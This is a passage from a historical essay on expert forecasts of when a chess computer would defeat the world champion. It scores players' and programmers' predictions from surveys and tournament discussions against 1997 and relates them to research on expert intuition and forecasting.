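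Berliner's attempt to beat MacHack is better evidence of what he could do with his knowledge of both fields. As a young programmer, he wanted his program, J. Biit, to win, and he soon discovered that MacHack always played the same game under the same settings. As a strong player, he knew which openings would suit J. Biit, and whenever it blundered, he added moves to its opening library to get it past that point. Eventually it scored 1½–½. "What a joke!!" he wrote later. He called this kind of preparation manicuring, because it made a program look good on a few examples without improving its play in general. When he saw Botvinnik's carefully chosen positions, he recognized the practice from his own early work.

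Berliner could see that the moves in PIONEER's analysis made no sense, and he could also see what sort of program would produce them. A grandmaster without programming experience might have admired PIONEER's solutions, and a programmer who played little chess might have missed the faults. Levy also used both skills when he tricked Chess 4.5 into a bad exchange. Both men were good at judging an existing program, but they could not tell from either skill how soon someone would build a machine hundreds of times faster, or how strong it would be.

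Berliner would have objected to counting Botvinnik as an expert in both fields. He thought that only someone who had never written a significant program could have made Botvinnik's comments on programming, and that Botvinnik should speak as a chess player and "not a computer person". By a strict test Berliner had a point, since Botvinnik directed the work while others wrote the code, and the resulting program never played a game. If we count Botvinnik only as a chess player, he was an unusually optimistic one, and Levy and Berliner are the only dual experts left. They made three dated forecasts of a machine's success. Levy's forecasts of 1978 and 1984 had wait ratios of 0.53 and 2.5, and Berliner's had a doubtful 0.38. Two were too early and one was too late, and none was as close as the forecast by Ray Kurzweil, who had no serious record as a chess player.

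## When both groups answered the same question

The players and programmers quoted so far spoke in different years and often about different events. Smyslov in 1963 and Hsu in 1990 had such different evidence that we learn little about their professions by comparing their answers. But on a few occasions, members of both groups considered the question together, usually at computer chess tournaments.

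### Tournament discussions, 1981 to 1988

On the last evening of a North American computer chess championship, some of the participants discussed when a program might become world champion. The magazine *Softline* reported their answers in January 1982. The discussion almost certainly took place at the 1981 championship, though it is sometimes placed at the 1982 one. The championship was annual, and the 1982 event was not held until October, in Dallas, according to the caption to a photograph by Newborn (1982), *Game room at 13th ACM North American Computer Chess Championship*.

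Monty Newborn, who wrote the program Ostrich at McGill University, thought a machine could become champion within five years. Mike Valvo, a chess master who often commentated at these tournaments, thought ten years was more likely. Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote Sargon, predicted fifteen, and Ken Thompson expected it to take more than twenty. A few people said it would never happen, but the most common view was that a program would win the title by 2000 or shortly afterward.

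| Forecaster, 1981 | Predicted year | Signed error | Wait ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monty Newborn | 1986 | −11 | 0.31 |
| Mike Valvo | 1991 | −6 | 0.63 |
| Dan and Kathe Spracklen | 1996 | −1 | 0.94 |
| Most common view | about 2000 | +3 | 1.19 |
| Ken Thompson | after 2001 | more than +4 | more than 1.25 |

These answers don't fit the usual story of optimistic programmers and skeptical players. Valvo, the only strong player among those named, was six years too early. Thompson, whose machine Belle had won the world computer championship the year before, gave the latest date. But he was predicting when a program would beat all comers, which is harder than winning one short match. If we judge him by 2006, when programs overtook the best human, he was right. The Spracklens came closest to 1997, but nobody recorded their reasons, so they may have been lucky.

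Newborn had been optimistic for years. At the 1977 world computer championship in Toronto, he recalled that the best players had come to laugh in 1970 and were now coming to watch. "Seven years from now they'll come to learn," he said, according to Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977). Seven years later, at the 1984 North American championship in San Francisco, Valvo sometimes had to admit that a computer's move was better than the one he had suggested to the audience, according to Marsland (1984). *Blitz Blasts Best*, Marsland's report, puts the two highest-rated programs, Cray Blitz and Belle, at 2200. A master could occasionally learn something from programs that strong, but they were still rated about 600 points below the champion.

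At the 1984 national conference of the Association for Computing Machinery, which included the San Francisco tournament, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would *ever* defeat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. The museum doesn't name the panelists, so we can't tell whether the disagreement was between players and programmers. Still, "never" was evidently a respectable opinion among experts thirteen years before a computer did it.

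It was losing ground by late 1988. Marsland also reported on a workshop at that year's championship in Orlando, where the most heated remarks were about whether and when computers would match the best humans. The participants reached no consensus, but there was a sense that this was inevitable.

### The Edmonton survey of 1989

The largest joint poll took place at the world computer chess championship in Edmonton, Canada, on 28–31 May 1989, six months after Larsen lost to Deep Thought and five months before Kasparov beat it. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, 24 teams from nine countries took part, and most games drew about 300 spectators. The commentators included Levy, Valvo, Danny Kopec and the Canadian champion, Kevin Spraggett. Deep Thought won all five of its games.

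Forty-three computer scientists and strong players said when they thought a program would be able to defeat the world champion. Levy and Newborn printed the results in *How Computers Play Chess* (1991), and Jay Whitley, a reader of the book, summarized them for the March 1993 newsgroup discussion and quoted five individual answers. Phelps and Whitley record that the mean of the answers that gave a year was 2005, and that the median looked to Whitley like 2000.

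Two of the five came from Feng-hsiung Hsu and Robert Hyatt, programmers familiar from earlier forecasts. David Cahlander worked for Control Data, the company whose computers had run the Northwestern program. Levy was an expert in both chess and computing, as was Larry Kaufman, an International Master who helped develop chess programs.

The last column of the table shows the rate of progress that each forecast date implies. Deep Thought was about 300 rating points below Kasparov in 1989, so a forecast of 1994 implies that machines would gain 60 points a year on him.

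| Answer, 1989 | Predicted year | Signed error | Wait ratio | Points gained on Kasparov per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 1994 | −3 | 0.63 | 60 |
| Larry Kaufman | 1995 | −2 | 0.75 | 50 |
| Robert Hyatt | 2000 | +3 | 1.38 | 27 |
| Median of the survey | about 2000 | +3 | 1.38 | 27 |
| Mean of the dated answers | 2005 | +8 | 2.0 | 19 |
| David Levy | 2014 | +17 | 3.13 | 12 |
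| David Cahlander | never | – | – | – |

Kaufman's answer, the one that followed the long-run trend of about 50 points a year, was the closest. Most of the others evidently expected progress to slow down, and it did. By May 1997 Deep Blue was probably about 70 points weaker than Kasparov, so machines had made up about 230 points in eight years, or 29 a year. Hyatt's answer and the median implied very nearly the same pace, at which a machine would have drawn level in about 1999.

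Deep Blue won sooner because the match was short. Hyatt explained in 1993 that he had taken the question to mean a world title match, and he mentioned one of 20 games. Over 20 games, Deep Blue's chance of winning would have fallen from about one in six to about one in eleven. Anyone who had a long title match in mind therefore had good reason to choose a date somewhat later than 1997, such as 2000, but hardly one as late as 2014.

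The gap between the mean and the median shows how late some of the dates were. If the earlier half of the answers averaged 1996, the later half must have averaged 2014, the year Levy chose. The group's typical answer was a good forecast, even though many of its members gave dates that were far too late.

It is not known whether those members were mostly players, or how the 43 answers divided between players and programmers. None of the five answers that Whitley quoted came from someone whose expertise was only in chess, and the one quoted "never" came from a computer specialist. The survey therefore shows what a group of well-informed people believed in 1989, but not which profession forecast better.

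### The newsgroup poll of 1993

After posting the Edmonton results, Whitley asked the newsgroup's readers the same question. Their median answer was 2008, eight years later than the Edmonton median, even though four of the eight years between the Edmonton survey and the event had already passed. The readers were a different and mostly anonymous group, so this doesn't prove that opinion had become more skeptical. But Hyatt, who answered both polls, did become more skeptical, moving his date from 2000 to the decade 2010–2020.

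Hyatt gave a chess player's reason for changing his forecast. For a couple of years he had been puzzling over how to make a program evaluate an isolated passed pawn, which has no enemy pawns in its way but also no neighboring pawns to protect it. Such a pawn can win a game by advancing or lose it by tying down the pieces that defend it. Hyatt could usually tell which was likely, but Cray Blitz couldn't search far enough ahead to find out. At a tournament two weeks earlier, it had created such a pawn from a solid position, then got so tied up protecting it that it was lucky to draw. The weakness was real, but a machine didn't have to fix it to beat Kasparov, and studying it closely moved Hyatt's forecast from three years too late to eighteen years too late.

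Three readers gave one date for a machine's first win in a single game against the champion and another for its first win in a match.

| Reader | First game | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roy Eassa | 1993 | 2003 |
| Don Wedding | 1996 | 2020 |
| Paul Rubin | 1996 | never |

Wedding and Rubin were exactly right about the game, which Kasparov lost in February 1996. But he lost the match only fifteen months later, whereas Eassa had expected a gap of ten years and Wedding one of twenty-four. A machine that can win one game in six is already close to being able to win a six-game match with some luck, so progress would have had to nearly stop for the gap to be long.

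### Extending the line

In 1986, three years before the Edmonton survey, Levy had made a much better forecast. He plotted the ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line to the world champion's level, which it reached in 1994. That gives a signed error of −3 years and a wait ratio of 8/11, or 0.73. He probably published the result in "When will Brute Force Programs beat Kasparov?", which the Chessprogramming wiki lists among his 1986 articles.

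The calculation needs only a starting year, two ratings and a rate of progress:

year = start + (champion's rating − program's rating) / yearly gain

The best programs at the 1984 San Francisco tournament had ratings of 2200. For the champion we can use 2780, Bobby Fischer's rating in Levy's column of that year. If programs gain 50 points a year, they will close the 580-point gap in 11.6 years, in about 1996.

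The yearly gain is harder to estimate because it depends on which early program we compare with those of 1984. MacHack alone has three different ratings for 1967. AI Impacts uses an estimate of 800 for the first complete program in 1957, but warns that the estimate's source is unclear. An article in Communications of the ACM mentions a program rated around 1600 by 1970, and Levy gave about the same figure for the best programs of 1974.

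The champion's rating is also somewhat uncertain, because Fischer's 2780 would have been about 2870 on the American scale used for the programs. The table gives the date for each target.

| Early rating | Gain per year to 1984 | Reaches 2780 | Reaches 2870 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 in 1957 | 52 | 1995 | 1997 |
| 1239 in 1967 | 57 | 1994 | 1996 |
| 1400 in 1967 | 47 | 1996 | 1998 |
| 1523 in 1967 | 40 | 1999 | 2001 |
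| 1600 in 1970 | 43 | 1998 | 2000 |
| 1600 in 1974 | 60 | 1994 | 1995 |

Every date falls between 1994 and 2001, so a person using this formula with any of these figures in 1984 could have come within four years of the right answer. That year, the panel of experts couldn't agree whether it would ever happen. Levy's date of 1994 corresponds to a gain of about 58 points a year.

A slowdown in progress changes the projected date much more. With the lower target, a gain of 30 points a year gives 2003 and a gain of 20 gives 2013. The forecast therefore depended mainly on whether the trend would last, which the formula can't predict. Levy seems to have lost faith in the trend, because the date he gave at Edmonton was twenty years later than his own projection, even though Deep Thought was by then slightly ahead of the trend line.

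Levy may have come to believe that programs needed a different kind of improvement. In 1990 he contributed a chapter, "How Will Chess Programs Beat Kasparov?", to the book for which Thompson (1990) wrote the preface. Its editors, Marsland and Schaeffer, describe his proposal as a form of knowledge engineering, or building an expert's knowledge into a program. They thought the idea was simple and powerful but quite hard to carry out. If Levy thought Kasparov would be safe until someone carried it out, 25 years was not an absurd guess.

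Forecasters can also extrapolate from a machine's speed. Richard Title did this in the 1993 discussion when another reader suggested that a commercial program on a new Pentium processor might beat Kasparov. Title estimated that the Pentium would be four times as fast as the previous chip. He reckoned this would add less than one ply, or under 200 rating points, so a program at 2400 would reach 2600 at best. He called that good but "still not in Kasparov's league".

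The same reasoning gives a date for the special-purpose machines. Under the rule that Deep Thought's builders used, a successor had to be about fifteen times as fast to make up the 300 points. Moravec estimated that speed doubled every 21 months over the long run, so this would take just under seven years, until 1996. That date is nearly right partly because two errors canceled out. Deep Blue was much more than fifteen times as fast as Deep Thought, but it gained less from its speed than the rule predicted.

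In *Crystal Balls*, written after the 1997 match, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions to determine who had been right, or almost right, and by what margin. He compared the predictions with both kinds of extrapolation, one based on positions examined per second and the other on the yearly gain in playing strength. He also considered whether Deep Blue was now stronger than Kasparov, but concluded only that it was among the world's top four players, along with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. Levy was hardly neutral, having made several of the predictions himself, but his verdict was sober at a time when many people were announcing the end of human supremacy.

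Other computer scientists had also noticed the trend. The day before the last game of the rematch, Joseph Traub of Columbia University wrote in a message reposted in *Deep Blue* that the improvement in machine chess had led to predictions of a machine champion by the late 1990s. He didn't say who had made the predictions.

### The scored forecasts together

Three months before the Edmonton survey, a New Zealand chess columnist called the programmers' predictions "wildly optimistic" and noted that the chess writers who had said "never" had all been wrong too (*‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, archived by Papers Past).

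The table tests that verdict using each person's wait ratio for forecasts of the champion's defeat. It leaves out predictions about grandmaster strength and undated forecasts other than "never". Each person has only one entry per period, their first dated forecast, so that people who made many forecasts don't dominate. The medians include the answers of "never".

| Group | Before 1980 | 1980–88 | 1989–94 | Median |
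| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing experts | Simon and Newell 0.25; Hofstadter never | Newborn 0.31; the Spracklens 0.94; Thompson over 1.25 | Adams 0.57; Hsu 0.63; Simon 1.0; Kurzweil 1.14; Hyatt 1.38; Cahlander never | 1.0 |
| Chess experts | Smyslov never | Valvo 0.63 | Larsen 5.0; Kasparov never | later than 5.0 |
| Dual experts | Levy 0.53 | Levy 0.73 | Kaufman 0.75; Levy 3.13 | 0.74 |

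On these figures, the computing experts did best. Their median forecast was exactly right, but only because five forecasts were too early, five were too late and one was correct. The columnist's description, "wildly optimistic", fits Simon and Newell in 1957 and Newborn in 1981, but not the group as a whole. The chess experts were too late in three cases out of four, and the dual experts were too early in three out of four.

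The computing experts' median doesn't depend much on the rule for choosing entries. Using each person's latest forecast instead of the first replaces Hsu's 1994 with his team's 1992, and Hyatt's 2000 with his 2015, but leaves the median at 1.0. The dual experts' median is also fairly stable. In a column for *The Spectator* (1978), written a few months after his *Die Zeit* interview, Levy wrote that the world champion might well be a program "within a decade or two". That range, 1988 to 1998, includes the right year. Using its midpoint instead of his earlier date raises the group's median only from 0.74 to 0.77.

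The chess experts' median changes far more easily, because it comes from only four people. Adding the dual experts lowers it from more than 5 to 1.9. Adding Berliner's doubtful forecast of 1992 as well lowers it to 0.75, which would mean the chess players' forecasts were too early. If we add the same forecasts to the computing experts instead, their median is 0.85. So the large difference between the two professions almost disappears when we include a few people who belonged to both.

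Two of the four chess experts are also in the table because they memorably said "never". The joint discussions are less affected by this selection, but they include hardly any players whose answers we know. Ten people gave answers in 1981 or 1989 that we can match to a name, and only Valvo was purely a chess expert. He expected a machine champion six years too soon.

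## The argument that a machine must think like a master

Some of the players who doubted that a machine would beat the champion explained why. Their reasons amount to this argument:

1. Playing chess at a champion's level requires judgment, planning and intuition.
2. Machines cannot have these abilities, or will not have them soon.
3. So no machine will beat the champion soon, or perhaps ever.

Hardly anyone stated the whole argument. Smyslov came close in 1963 when he said that no machine could rival human fantasy, as did Kasparov in 1989 when he said much the same of intuition and imagination. Other players thought that strong chess takes judgment but did not conclude that machines would fail. In a 1996 passage reprinted in Müller and Schaeffer's book, Bronstein wrote that computers could make brilliant moves, but that he believed from intuition and experience that they didn't always find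 the best way to conduct a game. Botvinnik was trying to write a program with a master's judgment, and in a 1994 interview in the same book he called it the only one in the world that didn't use brute force.

The argument's weak point is that "judgment" can mean either the ability to choose good moves in positions too complicated to calculate to the end or the way a master's mind chooses them. To beat a champion, a machine needs the first of these. Smyslov and Kasparov had good reason to doubt that machines would soon share human fantasy or intuition, but those are ways of thinking. Their argument works only if choosing good moves in such positions requires thinking as people do, and programs using full-width search tested that assumption.

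### How calculation can replace judgment

At the 22nd North American computer championship, M Chess, a program for an ordinary personal computer, lost to Deep Thought II. Kopec, Newborn and Valvo (1992), in *The 22d Annual ACM International Computer Chess Championship*, point to one critical mistake. Each side had a king, a rook and several pawns, and M Chess, playing White, was a pawn behind. Its rook could win the pawn back at once, but Valvo thought M Chess should first have pushed one of its own pawns to give its king an escape square when the black rook attacked. M Chess took the pawn, and four moves later it lost another of its own, leaving Black with two adjacent pawns and no white pawns in their way.

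A master can choose the pawn push by following the general rule that king safety comes first, because the pawn on offer will still be there next move. A program that only counts material can find the same move by looking further ahead. The table compares pushing the pawn with taking the one on offer at three depths, using the moves played in the game and one of Valvo's suggested lines.

| Search depth | If M Chess takes the pawn | If it frees its king first |
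| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ply | material is level | a pawn behind |
| 3 plies | material is level | material is level |
| 10 plies | a pawn behind | material is level |

The program rates the capture higher when it searches one ply, but it rates the pawn push higher when it searches ten, even though it has no rule about king safety. (A real program would examine many other lines and count more than material.) According to Kopec and colleagues, M Chess "just could not look deeply enough". Deep Thought II searched ten plies on most moves.

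Each extra ply of search turns a few more questions of judgment into questions of calculation. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec thought of testing people and programs on the same positions. They published a set of 24, half tactical and half strategic. Regan reports that modern programs solve the tactical ones instantly. Stockfish, a leading modern program, needs a search of 26 plies to solve the position that Bratko and Kopec considered hardest, and an eight-year-old PC completes that search within 20 seconds.

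A 1979 exhibition game in Hamburg between Levy and the Northwestern program shows both the strength and the limits of search. According to ChessBase, the program lost its queen because Levy's decisive move came just beyond the depth of its full search, where it considered only checks and captures. Near the end it had only a king and a pawn against Levy's king and queen. Chess players had known for more than a century that this particular ending was a draw. The program lacked this knowledge and evaluated its position as nine pawns behind, but it found a good defense by searching and drew.

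Masters' judgment could also be wrong. Nobody had been able to calculate the ending of king and queen against king and rook, so they relied on a rule of thumb that the defender's rook had to stay close to its king. Thompson calculated every position of this ending for Belle and found that the defender could often hold out much longer by moving the rook away. Regan describes how Thompson challenged the American grandmaster Walter Browne in 1978 to win with the queen against this defense. Browne had 50 moves to capture the rook. He failed at first, studied the ending extensively and then succeeded on the fiftieth move.

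### What an extra ply was worth

To measure how much deeper search improved a program's play overall, Thompson made Belle play against itself. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes the two experiments. The one published in 1982 had five 20-game matches, at search depths from three to eight plies. The two sides in each match were identical except that one searched a ply deeper. The deeper version gained an average of 246 rating points per ply.

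In an experiment published in 1983, Thompson and Joe Condon played six versions of Belle against one another, with search depths from four to nine plies. Each pair played 20 games, for a total of 300. Each additional ply raised the rating by an average of 217 points, with some sign that the gains shrank at greater depths.

Other programmers found similar figures. Berliner's team measured 195 points per ply for Hitech and 232 for Lotech, a version of Hitech with less chess knowledge. We would expect Lotech to gain more if search can partly replace knowledge, but the matches were too short to establish it.

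Heinz shows how little a 20-game match can prove. If a program scores a share *w* of the points in *n* games, the standard error of that share is

standard error = √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*)

A score of 15–5 corresponds to a lead of 191 rating points. With *w* = 0.75 and *n* = 20, the standard error is 0.097, so the 95 percent range for the true share runs from 0.56 to 0.94, or a lead of about 40 to 480 points. Heinz estimated that a reliable test for shrinking gains would need at least 1,000 games per match. By 2000 he had played 17,150 games with the program Fritz 6 and confirmed that the gains do shrink.

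The Northwestern program's games against people provided some evidence. David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote the program, entered it in a California tournament in July 1976. They used the same version as the year before, but ran it on a more powerful computer. Frey reports in *CHESS 4.5* that it won all five games against players rated 1693 to 1784. The result surprised Slate and Atkin more than anyone, as they had always considered the program a class below such opponents.

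In the 1980s, programmers had good evidence that depth improved play but could not tell how long the improvement would last. In 1990, two groups from Carnegie Mellon drew opposite conclusions. Berliner and his colleagues wrote that deeper search without more knowledge would not lead to championship chess "in any foreseeable time". Hsu and his colleagues predicted a rating of 3400 from a basic search of 14 or 15 plies. Murray Campbell co-wrote both papers. Regan places Deep Blue's eventual strength between the two projections.

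### Why full-width search overtook selective search

The Northwestern program had won the first three North American championships with a selective search, but Slate and Atkin thought it would soon collapse in "a series of ridiculous, humiliating blunders", as they wrote in an account that the Chessprogramming wiki quotes. The program used the same crude evaluation to score final positions and to decide which moves to examine, so it had no way to catch a mistake in its selection. In 1973, prompted by a suggestion from Peter Frey, a colleague at Northwestern, they switched to full-width search, which they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". Despite little testing, the new version won its first tournament a few months later.

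Small errors compound in a selective search. If a program's rules keep the best move 95 percent of the time, the chance that they keep every move in a line of eight correct plies is 0.95⁸, or 66 percent. According to *From Minimax to Manhattan*, early selective programs played poorly because they often neglected good moves. Cray Blitz also began as a selective program. *Computer Chess and Search* explains that the time it saved by discarding moves was often not worth the risk, and that a faster computer let the programmers change methods.

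Advice from strong players didn't always help. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) collects statements from five researchers on a conference panel. Hsu reported that capable chess experts had revised Deep Thought's evaluation several times without much improvement, and had occasionally made it play worse. He thought they had built in their own prejudices. He proposed letting experts say which features of a position mattered and using statistics from high-quality games to set most of the weights.

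Selective search later returned in a different form. Modern programs look less deeply at moves that did badly in an earlier, shallower search. They also spend little time on a position if a test shows it is so good that the player could safely skip a turn. Regan says such methods can reduce the factor by which each extra ply multiplies the work from about six to less than two. He also cites a 2014 experiment in which a then-current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program on hardware fifty times as fast.

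The critics who called brute force wasteful were right, but a machine could beat the champion without being efficient. McCarthy (1989), in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, thought that searches could become thousands or even millions of times more efficient. When Kramnik was preparing for a match planned for 2001, he compared Deep Blue's moves against Kasparov with those of Fritz on his laptop, and was shocked that Fritz usually chose slightly better moves in positional decisions.

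### Play aimed at the machines' faults

The players' best reply was that programs had poor judgment and that a person who knew this could beat them. Müller and Schaeffer list the main faults of the programs of the early 1990s. In closed positions, where locked pawns keep the armies apart, a player has to arrange pieces for a breakthrough many moves later, and programs could not search that far. They took pawns even when this left them with long-term weaknesses. They also counted a permanently trapped piece at nearly its full value.

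Bronstein exploited that last fault against Hitech in 1993 by trapping one of its rooks in the middle of the board, while Hitech still evaluated the material as balanced. In 1995 the Dutch grandmaster John van der Wiel won by following the usual advice to keep the position closed and wait. Bronstein preferred complications, and would give up a pawn and attack the king while the program's evaluation still favored its extra material.

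The Harvard Cup shows how long grandmasters kept beating computers. The last column of the table converts each year's score into the grandmasters' rating lead over the computers.

| Year | Grandmasters–computers | Computers' share | Grandmasters' lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 | 13½–2½ | 16% | 290 |
| 1991 | 12–4 | 25% | 190 |
| 1992 | 18–7 | 28% | 165 |
| 1993 | 27–9 | 25% | 190 |
| 1994 | 29½–18½ | 39% | 80 |
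| 1995 | 23½–12½ | 35% | 110 |

The lead shrank by more than half in six years, even though the best special-purpose machines stopped taking part after 1989. Joel Benjamin had 14 wins, five draws and no losses in this event before a commercial program beat him in 1995.

By then the standard tricks were also failing. In 1994 grandmaster Alexander Shabalov chose an unusual opening so that the program WChess could not rely on its stored moves. WChess gave up a pawn for a better position, as a human might, and won. The next year Susan Polgar lost to M Chess Pro after simplifying to an ending, which was supposed to be safe.

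Jonathan Schaeffer, who was on the 1991 panel with Hsu, made the doubters' case especially well, although he was a computer scientist. He said it was still very easy to set up a position that a computer could not understand, even if the machine became a thousand times faster. He therefore expected conventional methods to be inadequate against the champion "for a long time to come". He was probably right about such positions, but in a game the human has to reach one while the opponent tries to prevent it, and without making tactical mistakes. This became harder as programs searched deeper and programmers corrected known faults, and a few failures were enough to lose a six-game match.

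### The same belief and opposite errors

Many early computer scientists also thought that a machine would have to play somewhat as people do. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted a theory to explain which processes people use to solve problems and which mechanisms perform them. Simon and Newell disagreed with Smyslov only about whether machines could play that way. They expected programs to acquire good heuristics quickly. In 1968 McCarthy was counting on an intelligent program to beat Levy.

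This shared belief could explain why the two groups erred in opposite directions. Anyone who believes a machine must think like a master has to guess when it will learn to do so. Someone impressed by the first heuristic programs will probably guess too early, while someone impressed by the subtlety of master chess will guess too late or say "never". Neither will pay much attention to the steady rise in ratings.

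The next table sorts forecasts of the champion's defeat by what the forecaster thought a machine needed. It includes two that this history has not yet scored. McCarthy wrote in 1989 that known techniques and faster hardware could plausibly beat the champion within ten years, which gives a signed error of +2 years. On the 1991 panel, Tony Marsland expected the champion to lose a 12-game match within twenty-five years, for an error of +19. (Adding both moves the computing experts' median wait ratio from 1.0 to 1.14.)

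| What a machine would need | Forecaster | Wait ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-like heuristics, expected soon | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 0.25 |
| Human qualities that machines lack | Smyslov, 1963 | never |
| Human qualities that machines lack | Hofstadter, 1979 | never |
| Human qualities that machines lack | Kasparov, 1989 | never |
| Better judgment of positions | Hyatt, 1993 | 5.5 |
| Mainly faster search | Levy, 1986 | 0.73 |
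| Mainly faster search | McCarthy, 1989 | 1.25 |
| Mainly faster search | Deep Thought team, 1990 | 0.29 |
| Mainly faster search | Marsland, 1991 | 4.17 |

The pattern fits the explanation, but partly by definition, since anyone who thinks machines lack something essential will say "never". The people who relied on faster search are a better test. None of them said "never", but two were too early and two were too late. The Deep Thought team misjudged how soon it could build its machine, and Marsland was thinking of low-cost computers and a fairly long match. Giving up the idea that a machine must think like a master therefore helped people predict that the champion would lose, but not when. Larsen, Newborn and Valvo left no record of their reasons, so the explanation can't be tested on their forecasts.

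The belief was also more reasonable as a general principle than it looks after 1997. McCarthy later remarked, in a passage on the Chessprogramming wiki, that chess programs rely on the limited branching of the chess move tree. David Wilkins, another member of the 1991 panel, argued that Go was a better subject for AI research.

### Inexperience, pride and promotion

Some players may have judged machine chess by the weak programs they had met. This fits 1996 and 1997 well, when Kramnik and other grandmasters had mostly met commercial programs. It doesn't fit Larsen, who had just played four games against IBM's prototype when he said "twenty more years". It also can't explain why opinions differed so much in 1963, when every program was weak and everyone had seen the same poor results.

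Players also had their status to protect. Kasparov spoke of defending the human race, and Kramnik writes that he and Kasparov both risked their titles and reputations. Michie (1989) discussed a "grandmaster backlash" in a lecture in Edmonton, so the resentment was noticeable at the time. Kasparov was more moderate in private in 1990 than he had been in public the year before, which suggests that some of the bravado was for show. But Fischer and Averbakh had similar reasons for pride and still expected machines to succeed, while Hofstadter and David Cahlander said "never" even though they had no chess titles to defend.

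Kasparov and Schaeffer doubted that much faster hardware would make a machine strong enough. Ignorance of how fast hardware was improving explains their forecasts less well than it first seems to. Kasparov heard in 1989 and again in 1990 about plans to search a billion positions a second, and was still confident. Schaeffer understood computers and explicitly considered a machine a thousand times faster. Campbell's story of people who kept expecting ratings to level off suggests that this doubt was common and persisted after such predictions had repeatedly failed.

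Critics could suspect the researchers of promising early success to attract money. McCarthy complained in 1989 that funders wanted results they could claim would pay off within two years, and that the tournament schedule encouraged programmers to think only one to three years ahead. IBM hired Hsu and Campbell in 1989 partly for the publicity a victory would bring, and a year later their team named 1992 as a possible date. The team did have an incentive to promise early success, but it had also shown its calculation, and Hsu admitted that the calculation was crude.

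Chess was not always good publicity. McCarthy recalled persuading an official at the Pentagon's research agency to support a student's thesis on chess tactics, but the official asked the student not to acknowledge the agency when he published. The researchers who bet against Levy in 1968 also risked their own money, which they had no need to do if they only wanted attention.

Professional interests probably affected researchers' claims about methods more than their claims about dates. Berliner, whose Hitech relied more on chess knowledge than Deep Thought did, argued that speed alone would not be enough. Hsu's team, which built the faster Deep Thought, argued that it might be. When Hitech beat Bronstein in 1990, Berliner told a reporter that the win eclipsed Deep Thought's victories over Levy and Larsen.

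## What research on expert judgment says about the chess case

Psychologists often cite chess masters as people with excellent intuition. A grandmaster usually sees the most promising moves in a position at once, while a mediocre player may never consider the best one. Yet several grandmasters were badly wrong about when a machine would beat the champion. Research on other kinds of experts suggests this pattern is common.

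### When intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle a disagreement about intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was very good. They found they agreed about most things, including Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. Simon and William Chase had estimated in 1973 that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns.

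Kahneman and Klein name two conditions for trusting this kind of recognition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, or signs that reliably go with certain outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice to learn them. A fire commander can learn the signs that a building is about to collapse, but a stock trader can't learn public signs that a share will rise, because the price would already reflect them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback must be immediate and accurate.

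Choosing a chess move meets these conditions, but predicting the date of the champion's defeat does not.

| | Choosing a move | Dating the champion's defeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid cues | an exposed king is dangerous in game after game | no earlier defeat from which to learn the signs |
| Practice | thousands of games | one event |
| Feedback | within hours | after years or decades |

Simon had to wait ten years to learn that his 1957 forecast was wrong. He learned by how much only after forty years, when the event he had forecast had already happened and he could no longer use the feedback to predict it better.

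Forecasters had one useful cue, the steady rise in machines' ratings, but they needed a graph rather than intuition to use it. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1954 review by the psychologist Paul Meehl of about 20 studies that compared human predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the psychologists had. David Levy's forecasts are a small example from chess, since the line he drew in 1986 came much closer than the date he gave at Edmonton three years later.

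Experts can be good at one part of their job and poor at another, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but miss signs of fraud. Levy and Berliner were likewise better at judging programs than at predicting dates.

People also can't tell whether an intuition comes from skill by how confident they feel. Kahneman and Klein describe a student who could read fluently at four. Most people who are asked to guess her college grades choose grades as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. Without noticing, they have answered the easier question of how impressive her reading was. Some chess forecasters may have done the same by judging how impressive a program was instead of how fast programs were improving.

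### Tetlock's political experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. As Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, this raised the question of what the word "expert" meant. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as more of something, less of it or no change, and the expert gave a probability for each. Tetlock compared the probabilities with what happened and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

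According to Kahneman and Klein, the experts Tetlock studied made long-term political forecasts that were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Specialists did little better on their own subject than on others, and simple rules, such as assuming that the recent trend would continue, were more accurate than nearly all of them. Tetlock also found that people who explained everything by one big idea did worse than people who drew on many. Simon and Smyslov fit this pattern, since each relied on one idea about human thought. Levy fits it less well, because he changed his mind repeatedly without getting much better at predicting dates.

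Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible because large historical developments are too complex. Machine chess was easier to forecast because forecasters could extend the trend in the programs' Elo ratings, whereas politics has no comparable measure.

Knowledge may also have helped more in chess than in politics. The median wait ratio was 1.38 for the experts at Edmonton and 3.75 for the mostly anonymous newsgroup readers of 1993. The two groups answered in different years, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

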